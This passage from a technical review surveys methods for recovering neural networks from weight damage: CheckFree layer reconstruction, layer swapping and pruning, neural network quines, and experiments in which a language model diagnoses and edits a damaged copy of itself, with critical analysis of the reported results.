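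*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) cites a 2016 study which found that image classifiers could survive the loss of a layer only if they had skip connections. The 2023 paper repeated the test on a language model and found that only the first layer was crucial. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark deleted layers and swapped adjacent ones in eight models. The models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy.

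The first and last stages are harder to replace. The first turns individual tokens into a signal that the later layers can use, and the last prepares that signal for choosing the next token. Each has only one neighbour, so it can't be rebuilt by averaging two.

An extended version, CheckFree+, runs the first two stages in reverse order for half of the training data, and does the same with the last two. The two stages in each pair learn to do similar jobs, so if one fails, its partner's weights can replace it. CheckFree+ also keeps exact copies of the embedding table and the output table on neighbouring machines, because these are small compared with a stage. The reversed order slows training, so CheckFree+ is a poor choice when failures are very rare.

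### Training time with frequent failures

Blagoev and colleagues tested models with 124 million, 500 million and 1.5 billion parameters. They gave each stage a 5%, 10% or 16% chance of failing each hour, and simulated these failures and the delays of a network spread over five distant locations. The table shows how many hours the 500-million-parameter model needed to reach the same error on new text.

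| Chance of failure per stage per hour | Checkpointing | Redundant computation | CheckFree | CheckFree+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 558 | 420 | 368 | 355 |
| 10% | 622 | 420 | 406 | 368 |
| 16% | 634 | 420 | 563 | 461 |

"Redundant computation" is the paper's version of Bamboo's method. It beat both versions of CheckFree at the highest failure rate. It needed about 10,000 training steps at every rate, because it never loses the exact weights, but each step took 151 seconds, compared with about 91 for CheckFree. CheckFree therefore finishes sooner if it needs fewer than about 16,500 steps. It needed about 14,500 at the lowest failure rate, 16,000 at the middle one and 22,000 at the highest.

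This result depends heavily on how much redundant computation slows each step. The slowdown was 65% in this test but only about 20% in Bamboo's own test on BERT. At 20%, redundant computation would have finished in about 304 hours, ahead of CheckFree+ at every failure rate. With 1.5 times as many machines, though, those 304 hours would cost as much as 457 hours of CheckFree+, so CheckFree+ would still be cheaper at the two lower failure rates and cost about the same at the highest. Bamboo ran on machines with faster connections than the simulated network, and Blagoev and colleagues had to process data in smaller pieces to fit the extra layers into memory.

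The checkpointing results are harder to explain. The program saved the model only every 100 steps, or about every two and a half hours, so each failure lost a lot of work. Blagoev and colleagues report that CheckFree+ still did better at the 10% rate, even against checkpoints saved every ten steps. But with six stages, that rate means about one failure every 66 steps, and if each failure sets training back five steps, training should take fewer than 11,000 steps in total, compared with 14,500 for CheckFree+. Newer systems such as *FFTrainer* (2025) and *TierCheck* (2026) also reduce the overhead of saving checkpoints and reload them faster, and TierCheck's tests covered models with up to 40 billion parameters.

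The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained at the 16% failure rate for 30,000 steps, too few for it to finish learning. On four collections of text, its perplexity was 8% to 9% higher with CheckFree than without failures, and 1% to 6% higher with CheckFree+. These are good results given how often stages failed. Neither version can rebuild two neighbouring stages that fail at the same time.

### Replacing layers in a finished model

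A stage rebuilt during training only has to be a good starting point, because later training steps reduce its errors. A model in service normally gets no further training, so the errors would remain.

Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, tested how well the layers of finished models can replace each other. He copied one layer's weights over another's and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next token changed, using a score called KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. For each pair of layers, he took the worse of the two directions. In GPT-2-Medium, the best pair scored 0.036 and the first two layers scored 2.60. (The paper contradicts itself about the last layer, listing it among the replaceable ones in one sentence and among the irreplaceable ones in the next.)

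Newer models differed widely. In Llama 3.1 8B, 27 of the 31 pairs of adjacent layers scored below 0.05. In Qwen3 8B, no pair scored below 0.10, and the average was about 1.1. An operator would therefore have to test a model before relying on its layers to replace each other.

Skipping layers gave equally uneven results. Removing layer 17 from Qwen3 8B raised its perplexity by 2.5%, but removing layer 6 raised it by 73.9%. A lost stage would normally contain several layers. When Garcia removed five consecutive layers from Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity rose by about 85%, although he had used similarity tests to pick layers that were relatively safe to remove.

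Averaging, CheckFree's own method, may be worse still. Garcia reports that averaging two layers' weights can fail by orders of magnitude even when swapping the layers does little harm. One likely reason is that the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so weights in the same position in two layers may be unrelated. Suppose one neuron has a weight of 1 and its counterpart has a weight of −1, and ReLU then turns negative results into zero. For an input of 2, they output 2 and 0, which average to 1, but a neuron with their average weight, 0, would output 0.

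Blagoev and colleagues argue mathematically that training recovers after a rebuild, but they treat the new layer as an average of its neighbours' outputs, not of their weights. They also assume that the training error has a bowl shape with no false low points, which is not true of neural networks. The evidence for CheckFree therefore comes from its experiments, which include the training that follows a rebuild.

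Perplexity can also hide the loss of particular skills. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed one layer at a time from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Summaries usually stayed about as good, but removing certain layers sharply reduced scores in mathematics and programming. Some of the damaged models could no longer do simple arithmetic such as (7 + 5) − 6 or correctly close brackets in a program.

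Moderate retraining did not fully repair models that had lost more layers. Shrestha and colleagues retrained all the remaining weights on school mathematics problems, using solutions written by the intact model, and then tested the models on similar problems. Llama's score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before the damage, and Mistral's reached 11.3%, compared with 46.1%. These models were still missing layers. CheckFree replaces lost layers, so a model rebuilt that way might recover further. Nobody seems to have tested this on a finished model, and an operator with a clean copy would have no reason to try it.

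### Adjusting the weights that survive

A repair program can also leave the lost part empty and change other numbers to make up for it. *Hopscotch* (2025), a method for making language models faster, skips some of their attention parts and then trains only four scale factors per block, or 128 numbers in a model with 32 blocks. The original weights don't change.

An older method adjusts the surviving weights. Suppose a neuron computes 3x₁ + 2x₂ and loses its second weight. If the two inputs are nearly always equal, raising the first weight from 3 to 5 restores the output. The repair works only when the inputs are equal. For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the neuron would give 5 instead of 3.

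Raghavan, Li and Thomson (2020), in *Geometric algorithms for predicting resilience and recovering damage in neural networks*, look for such adjustments across a whole network. For a small change δ in the weights, they estimate the squared change in the output as

δᵀJᵀJδ

where J records how much each output changes when each weight changes. In the example, with both inputs equal to 1, J is (1, 1). Losing the second weight is a change of (0, −2), which gives 4. Raising the first weight as well makes the change (2, −2), which gives 0.

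Their program moves the network towards the damaged state in small steps. At each step, it looks for a change that brings the weights to be removed closer to zero while affecting the output as little as possible. They tested it on VGG11, an image classifier with 91% accuracy, by removing 30 filters from its convolution layers and 1,000 units from its fully connected layers. Accuracy stayed above 87% throughout. In another test, they removed 50 of the 60 filters in the first layer. The program needed 10 passes through the training data, compared with 70 for removing one unit at a time and retraining after each removal.

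The path starts from the intact network, but a sudden fault destroys weights before the program can take its first step. This makes the method poorly suited to real-time recovery from damage, the use Raghavan and colleagues propose. It would be more useful for hardware that is failing gradually, or for preparing adjusted weights in advance for the most likely failures, though an operator would then have to store those weights.

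## Neural network quines: networks that output their own weights

CheckFree takes replacement weights from neighbouring layers. A network that had learned to output its own weights could supply the replacements itself. In *Neural Network Quine*, Chang and Lipson (2018) trained what they believed were the first such networks. They suggested that self-replication could be a last resort for detecting damage in an AI system or returning it to normal.

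A quine is a program that prints its own source code. Douglas Hofstadter named it in 1979 after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. Chang and Lipson give this example in the programming language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s%%s)'
print(s%s)
```

The first line stores a text with a gap marked by %r. The second line uses that text as both the template and the content that fills the gap, so the program prints both of its own lines.

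### One weight at a time

A network quine cannot have one output for each of its weights, though that is the obvious design. A layer with A inputs and B outputs has A × B weights, so the last layer alone has more weights than the network has outputs. With 100 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that layer has 100,000 weights, and each further output adds another 100.

Chang and Lipson instead give the network the position of a weight, and the network returns that weight's value. A program can then list all the weights by running the network once for each position. Their network has 20,100 trainable weights, so a full copy takes 20,100 runs.

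Entering a weight's position as a plain number works badly. A network's output changes only gradually with its input, so the network would predict similar values for weights 500 and 501 even if they were very different. Chang and Lipson therefore give each position its own input, which is 1 when the network is predicting that weight and 0 otherwise. But connecting 20,100 inputs to a layer of 100 units takes about two million more weights, which the network would also have to reproduce. They avoid this by fixing these extra weights at random values and not requiring the network to reproduce them.

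The network therefore reproduces only about 1% of the numbers it uses. A program would have to preserve the random table separately or regenerate it from a seed, as MILR does with its test inputs.

### Training and regeneration

Training minimises the sum of the squared differences between the weights and the outputs:

L = Σ (f(c) − w_c)²

Here w_c is the weight in position c and f(c) is the network's output for that position. The weights are also the training targets, so every update to the weights changes the targets, which stay fixed in ordinary training. Chang and Lipson kept the targets fixed for one pass through all the positions and then updated them.

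The problem has a trivial solution. If all the weights are zero, every output is also zero, so the network reproduces itself perfectly but is useless for anything else.

Chang and Lipson also tried what they call regeneration, which replaces all the weights with the network's outputs for them. Repeated regeneration on its own soon shrank the weights to zero. The best results came from alternating it with single passes of ordinary training:

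| Stage | Total squared error | Typical error per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90.16 | 0.067 |
| After 100 passes of training | 32.10 | 0.040 |
| After ten rounds of training and regeneration | 0.86 | 0.0065 |

(Chang and Lipson describe the last column as the average absolute difference, but the figures match the square root of the average squared error.)

Some of the improvement may come from smaller weights rather than better copying. Halving all the weights and outputs would cut the total squared error to a quarter, although the copy would be no more faithful. Chang and Lipson judged from a picture that the weights were still a normal size, but they don't report the error relative to the weights.

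Even the best copy has more error than a typical fault would cause. With a scale factor of 0.001, flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight changes it by 0.128, a squared error of about 0.016. The copy's total squared error of 0.86 equals that of about 52 such flips. Replacing every weight with its copy to repair one would probably make the network worse.

### Copying and classifying digits

A repair method is useful only for a network that also does some other job. Chang and Lipson therefore trained a slightly larger quine to classify handwritten digits as well. It reached 90.41% accuracy, compared with 96.33% for an identical network trained only to classify digits, so it made about 2.6 times as many mistakes.

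Self-replication suffered more than digit classification. The combined error fell at first and then rose, because training kept improving classification at the expense of self-replication. With longer training, the classification error levelled off while the self-replication error grew out of control. Regeneration could not help, because this network also needs an image as input, and random images did not work well. Chang and Lipson therefore never obtained a network that did both tasks well.

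### Organism networks

Later researchers described quines in terms of fixed points, which are values that a procedure leaves unchanged. Here the procedure replaces each weight with the network's output for that weight, and a perfect quine's weights are a fixed point of it. Because computers round floating-point numbers, *Constructing Organism Networks from Collaborative Self-Replicators* (Illium, Zorn and colleagues, 2022) uses an approximate version, in which a network is an ε-fixpoint if every output differs from the corresponding weight by less than ε.

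They report that earlier networks from their group achieved an ε of 10⁻⁷ or less. Chang and Lipson's typical error was at least 65,000 times as large, but the group's networks have a much easier task. Their inputs include the current value of the weight as well as its position, so a network can reproduce all its weights by returning the value it was given, without storing any of them. Such a network can't recover lost values. If damage has changed a weight from 2 to 3, the network receives 3 and returns something close to 3.

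Illium and colleagues used these replicators to build what they call organism networks, in which a small network replaces each weight. A weight of 0.5 turns an input of 4 into 2, and the small network must learn both this multiplication and how to reproduce its own weights. Each small network has five inputs and, in the first experiment, three units per layer. It therefore has at least 15 weights, so an ordinary network could store 15 copies of each weight in the same space.

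The first organism network learned to add two numbers, and all its small networks could become replicators. The second classified digits in images of 15 by 15 pixels, with an accuracy of just over 80%. Only about a quarter of its small networks became replicators, mostly those connected to pixels near the edge of the image, which are usually blank. Switching off all the other small networks immediately ended the network's ability to classify digits. When Illium and colleagues switched off all the replicators, accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that most of the replicators would not need repair if damaged.

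### When self-output repairs damage

A network can reproduce itself perfectly and still be unable to recover from damage, though others do recover. Suppose a network has a single weight w, whose correct value is 2, and self-output replaces w with 0.5w + 1. This leaves 2 unchanged. If damage raises the weight to 3, the first replacement gives 2.5, the second gives 2.25, and further replacements bring it closer to 2.

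If self-output instead replaces w with 2w − 2, a weight of 2 still stays unchanged, but a damaged weight of 3 becomes 4 and then 6. This fixed point is called repelling, while the one in the earlier example is called attracting. Chang and Lipson's training error would be zero at both, so a low error does not show that a quine can repair itself.

With many weights, an error δ becomes approximately Jδ after one replacement, where J again holds the effect of each weight on each output. Repeated replacement removes small errors only if they eventually shrink in every direction, which requires all the eigenvalues of J to be smaller than 1 in magnitude. Suppose the error in one weight halves with each replacement and the error in another doubles. After ten replacements, an error of 1 in the first weight has shrunk to about 0.001, while an error of 0.001 in the second has grown to about 1. A quine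 with 20,100 weights has 20,100 independent directions, and a failure to shrink in any one of them is enough to prevent recovery.

Even an attracting fixed point only draws back values that are close enough to it. For example, repeatedly replacing w with w²/2 has an attracting fixed point at 0. A damaged value of 1 becomes 0.5 and then 0.125, but a damaged value of 3 becomes 4.5 and then about 10. If a flipped exponent bit produced a weight of 10³⁶, the network very likely could not recover. Errors in 8-bit weights are much smaller, so the network might recover from them.

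Some common types of network cannot meet the first condition. One example is a perfect quine with three layers of weights, no biases and ReLU activations. If all its weights become 1% too large, the error enters the calculation once in each layer, so the weights it outputs are about 3% too large. If these outputs replace the old weights and the process repeats, the next three copies are 9%, 31% and 124% too large. If the weights start out 1% too small, they shrink towards zero instead. Most damage contains at least a little of this kind of error, and it grows with each replacement.

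Chang and Lipson used a different non-linear step, SELU, which follows this rule only roughly, but their network's weights still shrank to zero under regeneration alone, as expected from the rule. Illium and colleagues likewise report that when randomly initialised networks repeatedly replace their weights with their outputs, the weights usually go to zero or infinity. A replicator that returns its first input is even less stable than the quine in the example. If its weights are 1% too large, the value it receives is also 1% too large, so with three layers the first copy is about 4% too large.

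Illium and colleagues tested how long replicators survive noise. They added a small random disturbance, then repeatedly replaced each network's weights with its outputs. They counted how many replacements it took for some output to differ from its weight by 10⁻⁵ or more, and how many it took for the weights to diverge. Replicators from the addition task lasted longer on average than replicators trained individually or even perfect ones built by hand. Those from the digit task were much less robust.

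The paper describes the disturbance as noise on the initial input, which is not quite the same as damaged memory. However, the test came from an earlier study, and a change logged in that study's code repository, Illium and Zorn's *self-replicating-neural-networks* (2021), added the noise to the weights instead.

In either case, the counts measure how slowly copying goes wrong, not whether the original weights come back. A replicator that lasts for 50 replacements instead of 20 is more stable, but it has not repaired anything. At an attracting fixed point, a small enough disturbance would die out and the network would remain a replicator indefinitely.

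### Copies made from damaged weights

The main objection to using self-output for repair is that a damaged network has to generate the copy from its damaged weights. The Python quine has the same problem. If a fault changes "print" to "prinf" in the first line, the program still runs because the second line is intact, but it prints the mistake in both lines of the copy, and the copy fails when run.

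One wrong weight in the last layer of a network can change the output for every position. Replacing all the weights with these outputs could turn one wrong weight into 20,100. Generating the outputs while the network is intact and storing them would be an ordinary backup, and a worse one than a direct copy of the weights, which takes no training and has no errors.

Attracting fixed points are a partial answer. In the first example above, a weight of 3 produced a copy of 2.5, which is closer to the correct value of 2. So a damaged network can, in principle, produce a better copy than itself. But this works only if the numbers that determine the correct value are undamaged. In the rule 0.5w + 1, those numbers are 0.5 and 1. If a fault changed the 1 to a 3, the fixed point would move from 2 to 6, and repeated copying would lead to the wrong value. In a quine, the fixed part of the rule consists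 of the program and the random table, so these must stay intact.

A rule with only one attracting point would also lead to the same weights whatever the network had learned. To preserve learned weights, a rule needs many attracting points, far enough apart that damage does not move the network from one to another. For example, rounding to the nearest multiple of 10 restores a 40 that was damaged to 43, but turns a 40 that was damaged to 47 into 50. It also limits each weight to a tenth of the possible values. An attracting quine would therefore amount to an error-correcting code, and its weights would have to be constrained, as they are in Projection Healing and the real-number code.

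Self-output is more likely to repair a weight if a checksum has already shown which one is wrong. A program can then replace only that weight with the quine's output for it. How well this works depends on how strongly the weight affects that output. If changing the weight by 1 changes the output by 0.05, an error of 0.128 shrinks to about 0.006, plus the quine's usual copying error of about 0.0065. The idea is plausible, since Chang and Lipson cite a 2013 study that used some of a network's weights to predict the rest, but nobody seems to have tested it on a quine. It would also have to beat resetting the weight to the layer's average, which requires no special training.

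Chang and Lipson also suggested using self-replication to detect damage, by comparing each weight with the network's output for it. An error of 0.128 might well stand out, because it is about 20 times their best quine's typical copying error, but an error of 0.004, or four steps of an 8-bit weight, would not. The comparison takes 20,100 runs of the network, while a hash would detect both errors by reading the weights once. Replicators that receive the current value of a weight as input are even less suitable, because their output follows the damaged value and the two still roughly match.

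### Exact copies from a stored description

Schmidgall (2021), in *Self-Replicating Neural Programs*, objects that neural network quines rely on a separate program to train the network, query it for each weight and put the answers in place. His network outputs, one character at a time, the source code of the program that trains it. When the code is correct, the program writes it to a new file and runs it, and the new program trains another network from random weights.

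Text has an advantage over weights because the program picks the most likely character at each step. A slightly wrong weight may change the probabilities without changing which character is most likely, so the text can still be perfect. Schmidgall argues that such programs could easily repair damage from cosmic rays or faulty hardware, but he did not test this. The program also keeps a copy of its own text in memory to check the network's output, and a repair program could use that copy directly.

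The process restores the program but not the network's weights, so the network has to be trained again in each generation. In a competition between slightly varied programs, the first ones took 175 seconds on average to produce a copy, and later ones took 41.

A network can reproduce its own weights exactly if people design it instead of training it. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (Norton, 2026) describes networks whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1. Each unit adds up whole numbers and outputs 1 if the total is at least zero, and 0 otherwise. With the threshold set halfway between −1 and 0, an error of less than one half in the total does not change the output. Small errors therefore disappear at every step, whereas a trained network that outputs approximate weights loses information in each generation.

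Norton's smallest example is a network of 143 units, stored as a list of records in the memory of a larger network that runs it. A description of the smaller network is stored beside it. Like the Python quine, the stored network uses this description twice. It uses the description to build a new network in the next section of memory, then copies the description for the new network to use. The copy is exact in every generation.

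Repeating each unit makes the network more resistant to noise. With three copies of every unit, each sum can be wrong by up to 1.5 instead of 0.5, and in the next layer the two correct copies outweigh a single wrong one. Norton tested this on a larger network that works as a simple computer and outputs its own complete description of more than 160,000 bytes. At a noise level of 0.10 (the standard deviation of the error in each sum), the ordinary version failed after 143 bytes. The tripled version produced the whole description without error at noise levels up to 0.25.

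This noise affects the calculations but leaves the stored description intact. If a bit in the description flips, the network builds its successor from the wrong description and passes on the error. Damage in the next section of memory does no harm, because the network clears that section before building there. The method therefore repairs a damaged network the way reloading a clean copy does, and it depends just as much on having a clean copy. The larger network that runs everything does not reproduce itself, so its weights need separate protection.

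### Neural cellular automata

Neural cellular automata are a better-known example of a different kind of self-repair. A neural cellular automaton is a grid of cells, such as the pixels of a picture, in which every cell uses the same small network to update its state from its neighbours' states. The cells can be trained to grow a picture from a single cell and to regrow it after part of it is erased.

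In this case the damage is to the picture, while the small network that regrows it keeps its original weights. Training has made the picture an attracting point of the network's rule. If a bit flips in one of the shared network's weights, every cell follows the wrong rule, and nothing in the picture restores the weight. A majority vote could restore it if each cell had its own copy of the network, but this would be ordinary replication.

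Patterns in such a grid can also copy themselves, sometimes inaccurately. Sinapayen (2023), in *Self-Replication, Spontaneous Mutations, and Exponential Genetic Drift in Neural Cellular Automata*, found patterns whose descendants drifted exponentially away from their ancestors, even with no randomness in the rule and no change to the network's weights. The patterns passed small differences on to their copies, and nothing brought later generations back towards the original.

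## A language model that repairs a damaged copy of itself

A damaged quine has to generate its copy from damaged weights, but an undamaged model could inspect a damaged one and work out a repair. Fan, He and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a preprint from November 2026. They damaged a copy of Qwen3.5 27B, an open language model with 27 billion weights, and gave the original model tools for examining and editing the copy. The tools included no repair procedure, so the model had to devise one.

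### The damage and the tools

Fan and colleagues damaged one weight matrix in layer 30 of the copy's 64. The matrix produces the output of the layer's feed-forward part, and each row produces one of the numbers that the layer adds to the signal running through the model. The researchers overwrote eight neighbouring rows (139,264 weights) with random numbers whose standard deviation was 200 times the matrix's normal value. The typical size of a weight in those rows rose from about 0.01 to about 2.

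The damaged copy got all of its first 64 practice problems in mathematics wrong. On about 30% of them it repeated itself until it ran out of tokens, and on the rest it produced broken text.

The original model, called the editor, received these results and was told that some of the copy's values were corrupted, as might happen in a hardware fault, but not which values or how. The editor could run Python code on the copy's weights up to 200 times. It could also run the copy up to 20 times, to test an edit on practice problems or to read the copy's activations. The software blocked every form of training.

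### From a wrong guess to the damaged matrix

The editor started with the copy's activations. They grew from about 0.5 at the first layer to about 225 at the last, and some were "not a number", so the editor first guessed that the damage was in the earliest layers. The growth was weak evidence, because every layer adds to the signal, so it tends to grow with depth in healthy models too. Comparing the activations with those of an undamaged model, as in BitFlipScope, would have shown where the copy began to differ, but the editor measured only the damaged copy.

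The editor first capped unusually large weights. The share of answers that ran out of tokens rose from 31.2% to 68.8%, so it dropped the edit. A second attempt did not help either.

The editor then divided the largest weight by the median weight, ignoring signs, in every layer's feed-forward output matrix and most of the attention output matrices. The ratio was 1,397 for the damaged matrix and at most 162.3 for any other. This identified the right matrix, but the first attempt to repair it also failed. When the editor capped the weights in that matrix and in layer 0 at five times the median, 81.2% of answers ran out of tokens, compared with 37.5% without the edit.

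Dropping this edit may have been a mistake, because more unfinished answers could mean that the copy had started reasoning again instead of stopping early. The early tests seem to have used a lower token limit than the final test, and with a limit of 4,096 tokens, even the undamaged model failed to finish 80.5% of its answers to practice problems. Fan and colleagues do not report how many of the answers were correct.

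The editor then raised the cap to 15 times the median. Because it had wrongly concluded that the corruption was widespread, it applied this cap to 19 healthy matrices in layers 0 to 10 as well as to the damaged one. The copy began to solve problems. The editor also tried resetting some other parameters, but this made the results worse, so it went back to the cap alone. The edited copy answered 26.7% of the problems correctly in a final test at the full limit of 16,384 tokens, and the editor submitted the edit.

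### How much accuracy came back

Fan and colleagues tested the repaired copy on 200 mathematics problems that the editor had not seen, and on 100 problems from each of six image benchmarks. (Qwen3.5 models accept images as well as text.)

| Test | Undamaged | Damaged | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics in text | 58.5% | 0.0% | 33.0% |
| MathVista | 86.0% | 3.0% | 67.0% |
| MathVerse | 76.0% | 0.0% | 55.0% |
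| MMStar | 73.0% | 4.0% | 60.0% |
| HallusionBench | 89.0% | 14.0% | 69.0% |
| POPE | 89.0% | 23.0% | 81.0% |
| ScreenSpot-v2 | 93.0% | 0.0% | 89.0% |
| All six image benchmarks | 84.3% | 7.3% | 70.2% |

The paper's abstract gives a return to over 80% of the original accuracy, which is true of the image tasks, but it omits the figure for mathematics, which is only 56%. The image results are still useful evidence that the repair works beyond the practice problems, because the editor had tested it only on mathematics in text. An edit that suited only those problems would probably not have helped the copy find the right button on a screenshot, the task in ScreenSpot-v2.

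Most of the remaining loss in mathematics came from capping the 19 healthy matrices. When Fan and colleagues capped only the damaged matrix, the copy solved 55.0% of the 200 problems. It missed 22 that the undamaged model had solved and solved 15 that the undamaged model had missed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they capped only the 19 healthy matrices, the copy solved one problem.

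The full repair changed 158,399 weights. Judging by the spread of the noise, about 134,000 of these were probably in the damaged rows and roughly 25,000 were healthy. Capping those few healthy weights seems to have lowered the score by 22 percentage points. Large weights are often important, and Liu and Chen found the same of large activations, so a repair program that treats every outlier as damage can do a lot of harm.

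### New values in the damaged rows

The repair restored the model's function, but none of the repaired weights in the eight rows equals its original value, and the new values are unrelated to the old ones. About 96% of the random numbers exceeded the cap of 0.108 in magnitude, so nearly every weight in the rows became either 0.108 or −0.108, keeping the sign of its random number.

The new values are far from the originals. The error in the damaged rows, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared differences from the original weights, fell from 825 to 39.9 after the repair. Setting all eight rows to zero, as RADAR does with suspect groups, would have reduced it to 3.85.

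The copy works anyway because the model can tolerate a lot of noise in these rows. Before the experiment, Fan and colleagues tried three noise levels on 24 easy problems, with four answers to each:

| Spread of the noise | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No noise | 69.8% |
| 20 times normal | 70.8% |
| 60 times normal | 66.7% |
| 200 times normal | 0.0% |

They chose the highest noise level because the weaker levels did not break the model. A repair therefore only had to reduce the noise to about a third of its strength to reach a level that the model tolerated well. The cap reduced it to about a twentieth.

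### Would a simple outlier scan have been enough?

For this fault, a short fixed program would almost certainly have worked. It could calculate the same ratio for every output matrix, pick the matrix with the highest ratio, and cap its weights at 15 times the median. That repair scored 55.0%, compared with 33.0% for the editor's own. The program would need no record of the original weights, because eight bad rows hardly change a matrix's median.

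Fan and colleagues did not compare the editor with such a program, with BitFlipScope or with ordinary retraining. Anyone writing the program now would already know what the fault looked like, whereas the editor had to find a useful measure among many possible ones. But looking for abnormally large weights is an obvious first check, and BARE-AI already resets outliers.

A scan by row would have been even more precise. The weights in each damaged row were typically about 200 times as large as those in other rows, so the program could have identified all eight rows and set them to zero.

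Noise of this kind is also easy to spot whenever it is strong enough to do measurable harm. Noise at 20 times the normal spread would have given the matrix a ratio of about 140, lower than that of at least one healthy matrix, but it did no measurable harm. At 60 times, the ratio would have been about 420, which stands out clearly.

Bit flips are often harder to detect. Flipping one of the lower exponent bits of a bfloat16 weight can turn 0.01 into 0.16. In the damaged matrix, that would be about 22 times the median, far below the ratio of 162.3 in a healthy matrix. The ratio would also miss Guo and colleagues' attacks, which kept every changed weight within its layer's range.

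Fan and colleagues tested only one kind of damage, at one strength and in one place. They ran a single repair session for each model, so the success rate is unknown. They leave other kinds, strengths and places to future work.

Their other experiment suggests that results can vary a lot between sessions. The 27B model tried to improve its own healthy weights in eight sessions that differed only in the random numbers used to generate the editor's replies. Five sessions ended without a submitted edit, and the other three produced gains of 0.5 to 6.6 percentage points.

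### The editor had a clean copy

The model that made the repair ran on the original weights throughout and used the damaged copy only for test runs and measurements. Fan and colleagues explain that this kept the damage from limiting its reasoning. The damaged copy could not have made the repair itself, since it could not solve any of the practice problems.

A complete clean copy of the model existed on the system, and an operator could have used it to restore the eight rows exactly. The session seems to have run to its limit of two and a half hours. The model takes up 54 GB in bfloat16, so reloading it from a disk that reads 5 GB per second would take about 11 seconds, and downloading it over a 100-megabit connection would take about 72 minutes.

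The experiment is a better test of diagnosis than of self-repair, and for that purpose it was fairly well controlled. The editor's code could have opened the original weight files, but Fan and colleagues checked all 233 pieces of code from the repair sessions and found that none had read anything outside its working folder.

*Self-WSP* (2026) describes a method closer to self-repair, although it aims to improve a model rather than repair damage. A small model proposes changes to its own weights, and the system keeps a change only if the model then solves more practice problems. The model uses the changed weights to propose the next change, so a fault in them could affect its ability to find a repair.

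### Why the smaller models failed

Fan and colleagues gave the 2B, 4B and 9B models of the same family the same task, with similar damage to copies of each. None of them recovered any accuracy:

- **The 2B model** never read a weight, because 99% of its code failed.
- **The 4B model** misread an overflow in its own calculations and placed the fault in layer 21, six layers too late. It then added noise to many matrices.
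- **The 9B model** printed the spread of every feed-forward output matrix. The damaged one had about eight times the spread of any other, but the model did not follow this up. It submitted changes to other parameters, although its edited copies had not solved a single problem in 17 tests.

The paper concludes that self-repair emerges with scale, but one session per size in a single model family is weak evidence for a general trend. The 9B result also shows that the fault was not hard to find, because a program that picked the matrix with the largest spread would have located it. The larger model's advantage was in using its measurements and test results to choose the next step.

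### Weight-space programming

The experiment builds on a blog post by Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, published on 2 November 2026. They introduced the term "weight-space programming" to describe a language model directly reading and writing another network's weights, without training. In their best-known example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that often repeated itself until it ran out of tokens.

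The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」* that Astra traced the repetition to a signal from two layers and weakened it by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The small model's score on MATH-500, a mathematics test, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The same approach raised the score of Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself, only from 6.8% to 7.7%. The edit therefore seems to have unblocked skills that the first model already had. Such edits could suit damaged models, because a fault can block skills that the undamaged weights still support.

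Successful edits do not prove that the editor understands the network. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, warns that a model may find a good edit by searching. In the repair session, the editor identified the damaged matrix by calculation, but it chose the cap of 15 times the median by trying values and keeping one that worked. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Hindustan Times, in *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, that Astra's abilities probably came from training on earlier experiments by people.

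### Repairs that depend on traces of the fault

A separate study, *Weight-Space Programming for Vision-Language Model Repair* (Aluguvelly, 2026), shows how easy a planted fault can be to detect. Aluguvelly had Astra repair two small models that answer questions about images, SmolVLM-256M and LFM2-VL-450M, without giving it the original weights. He had damaged the models by multiplying some rows of weights by constants, adding noise to other weights and reversing the signs of others.

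At first the repairs restored most or all of the lost accuracy. SmolVLM's accuracy rose from 38.5% to 83.9%, compared with 83.3% before the damage, and LFM2-VL's rose from 55.5% to 72.5%, compared with 75.0% before the damage. Astra restored most of the multiplied weights bit for bit.

These repairs relied on an accidental difference in numerical precision. The original weights had 16-bit precision, but Aluguvelly calculated most of the damage in 32 bits, which left extra digits in the damaged weights. As a decimal analogy, suppose every healthy weight has two decimal places. If damage multiplies a row of weights by 1.37, a weight of 0.25 becomes 0.3425, and the extra digits show that it has changed. Dividing the row by 1.37 returns all its weights to two decimal places, which identifies 1.37 as the factor.

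Aluguvelly then rounded the damaged weights to 16 bits. Rounding didn't change the models' answers, so the damage was just as severe, but most of the repairs failed. SmolVLM gained only 0.3 percentage points on average, and five of six sessions ended without an edit. LFM2-VL gained 3.6 points. Some sessions still found its multiplied rows, because the factors were large enough for the rows to stand out, but none found the noise.

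Rounded weights can still contain statistical clues. Multiplying the whole numbers by 1.4 and rounding never gives 2, 5 or 9, and multiplying a row of weights leaves similar gaps. Astra did not look for these gaps in SmolVLM until Aluguvelly added a sentence to the prompt suggesting a suitable statistic. Accuracy then rose by an average of 19.7 points across six damaged versions. A sentence naming an irrelevant statistic raised it by 0.7 points.

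Faults that only move weights around leave fewer clues. Astra did not find swapped rows or columns without help in either model, although Aluguvelly ran only one session for each case. When he told it that columns had been swapped in SmolVLM, it reversed 1,531 of the 1,536 swaps.

Fan and colleagues stored their damaged matrix in the same 16-bit format as the rest of the model, so extra digits cannot explain their result. The fault was detectable from the size of the weights. Aluguvelly notes that a bit flip in a bfloat16 weight also leaves no extra digits, so his most successful repairs provide little evidence about that kind of damage.

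Simpler methods also did well in his tests. With the extra digits present, a fixed program recovered 40.6 of the 45.3 percentage points that Astra gained on SmolVLM, though he wrote it after seeing how Astra made the repair. On rounded weights, ordinary training of the affected matrix gained 36.5 points, against 19.7 for Astra with the hint. Training did not restore the original values, but it is the better choice for an operator who needs only accuracy and has correct answers to train on.

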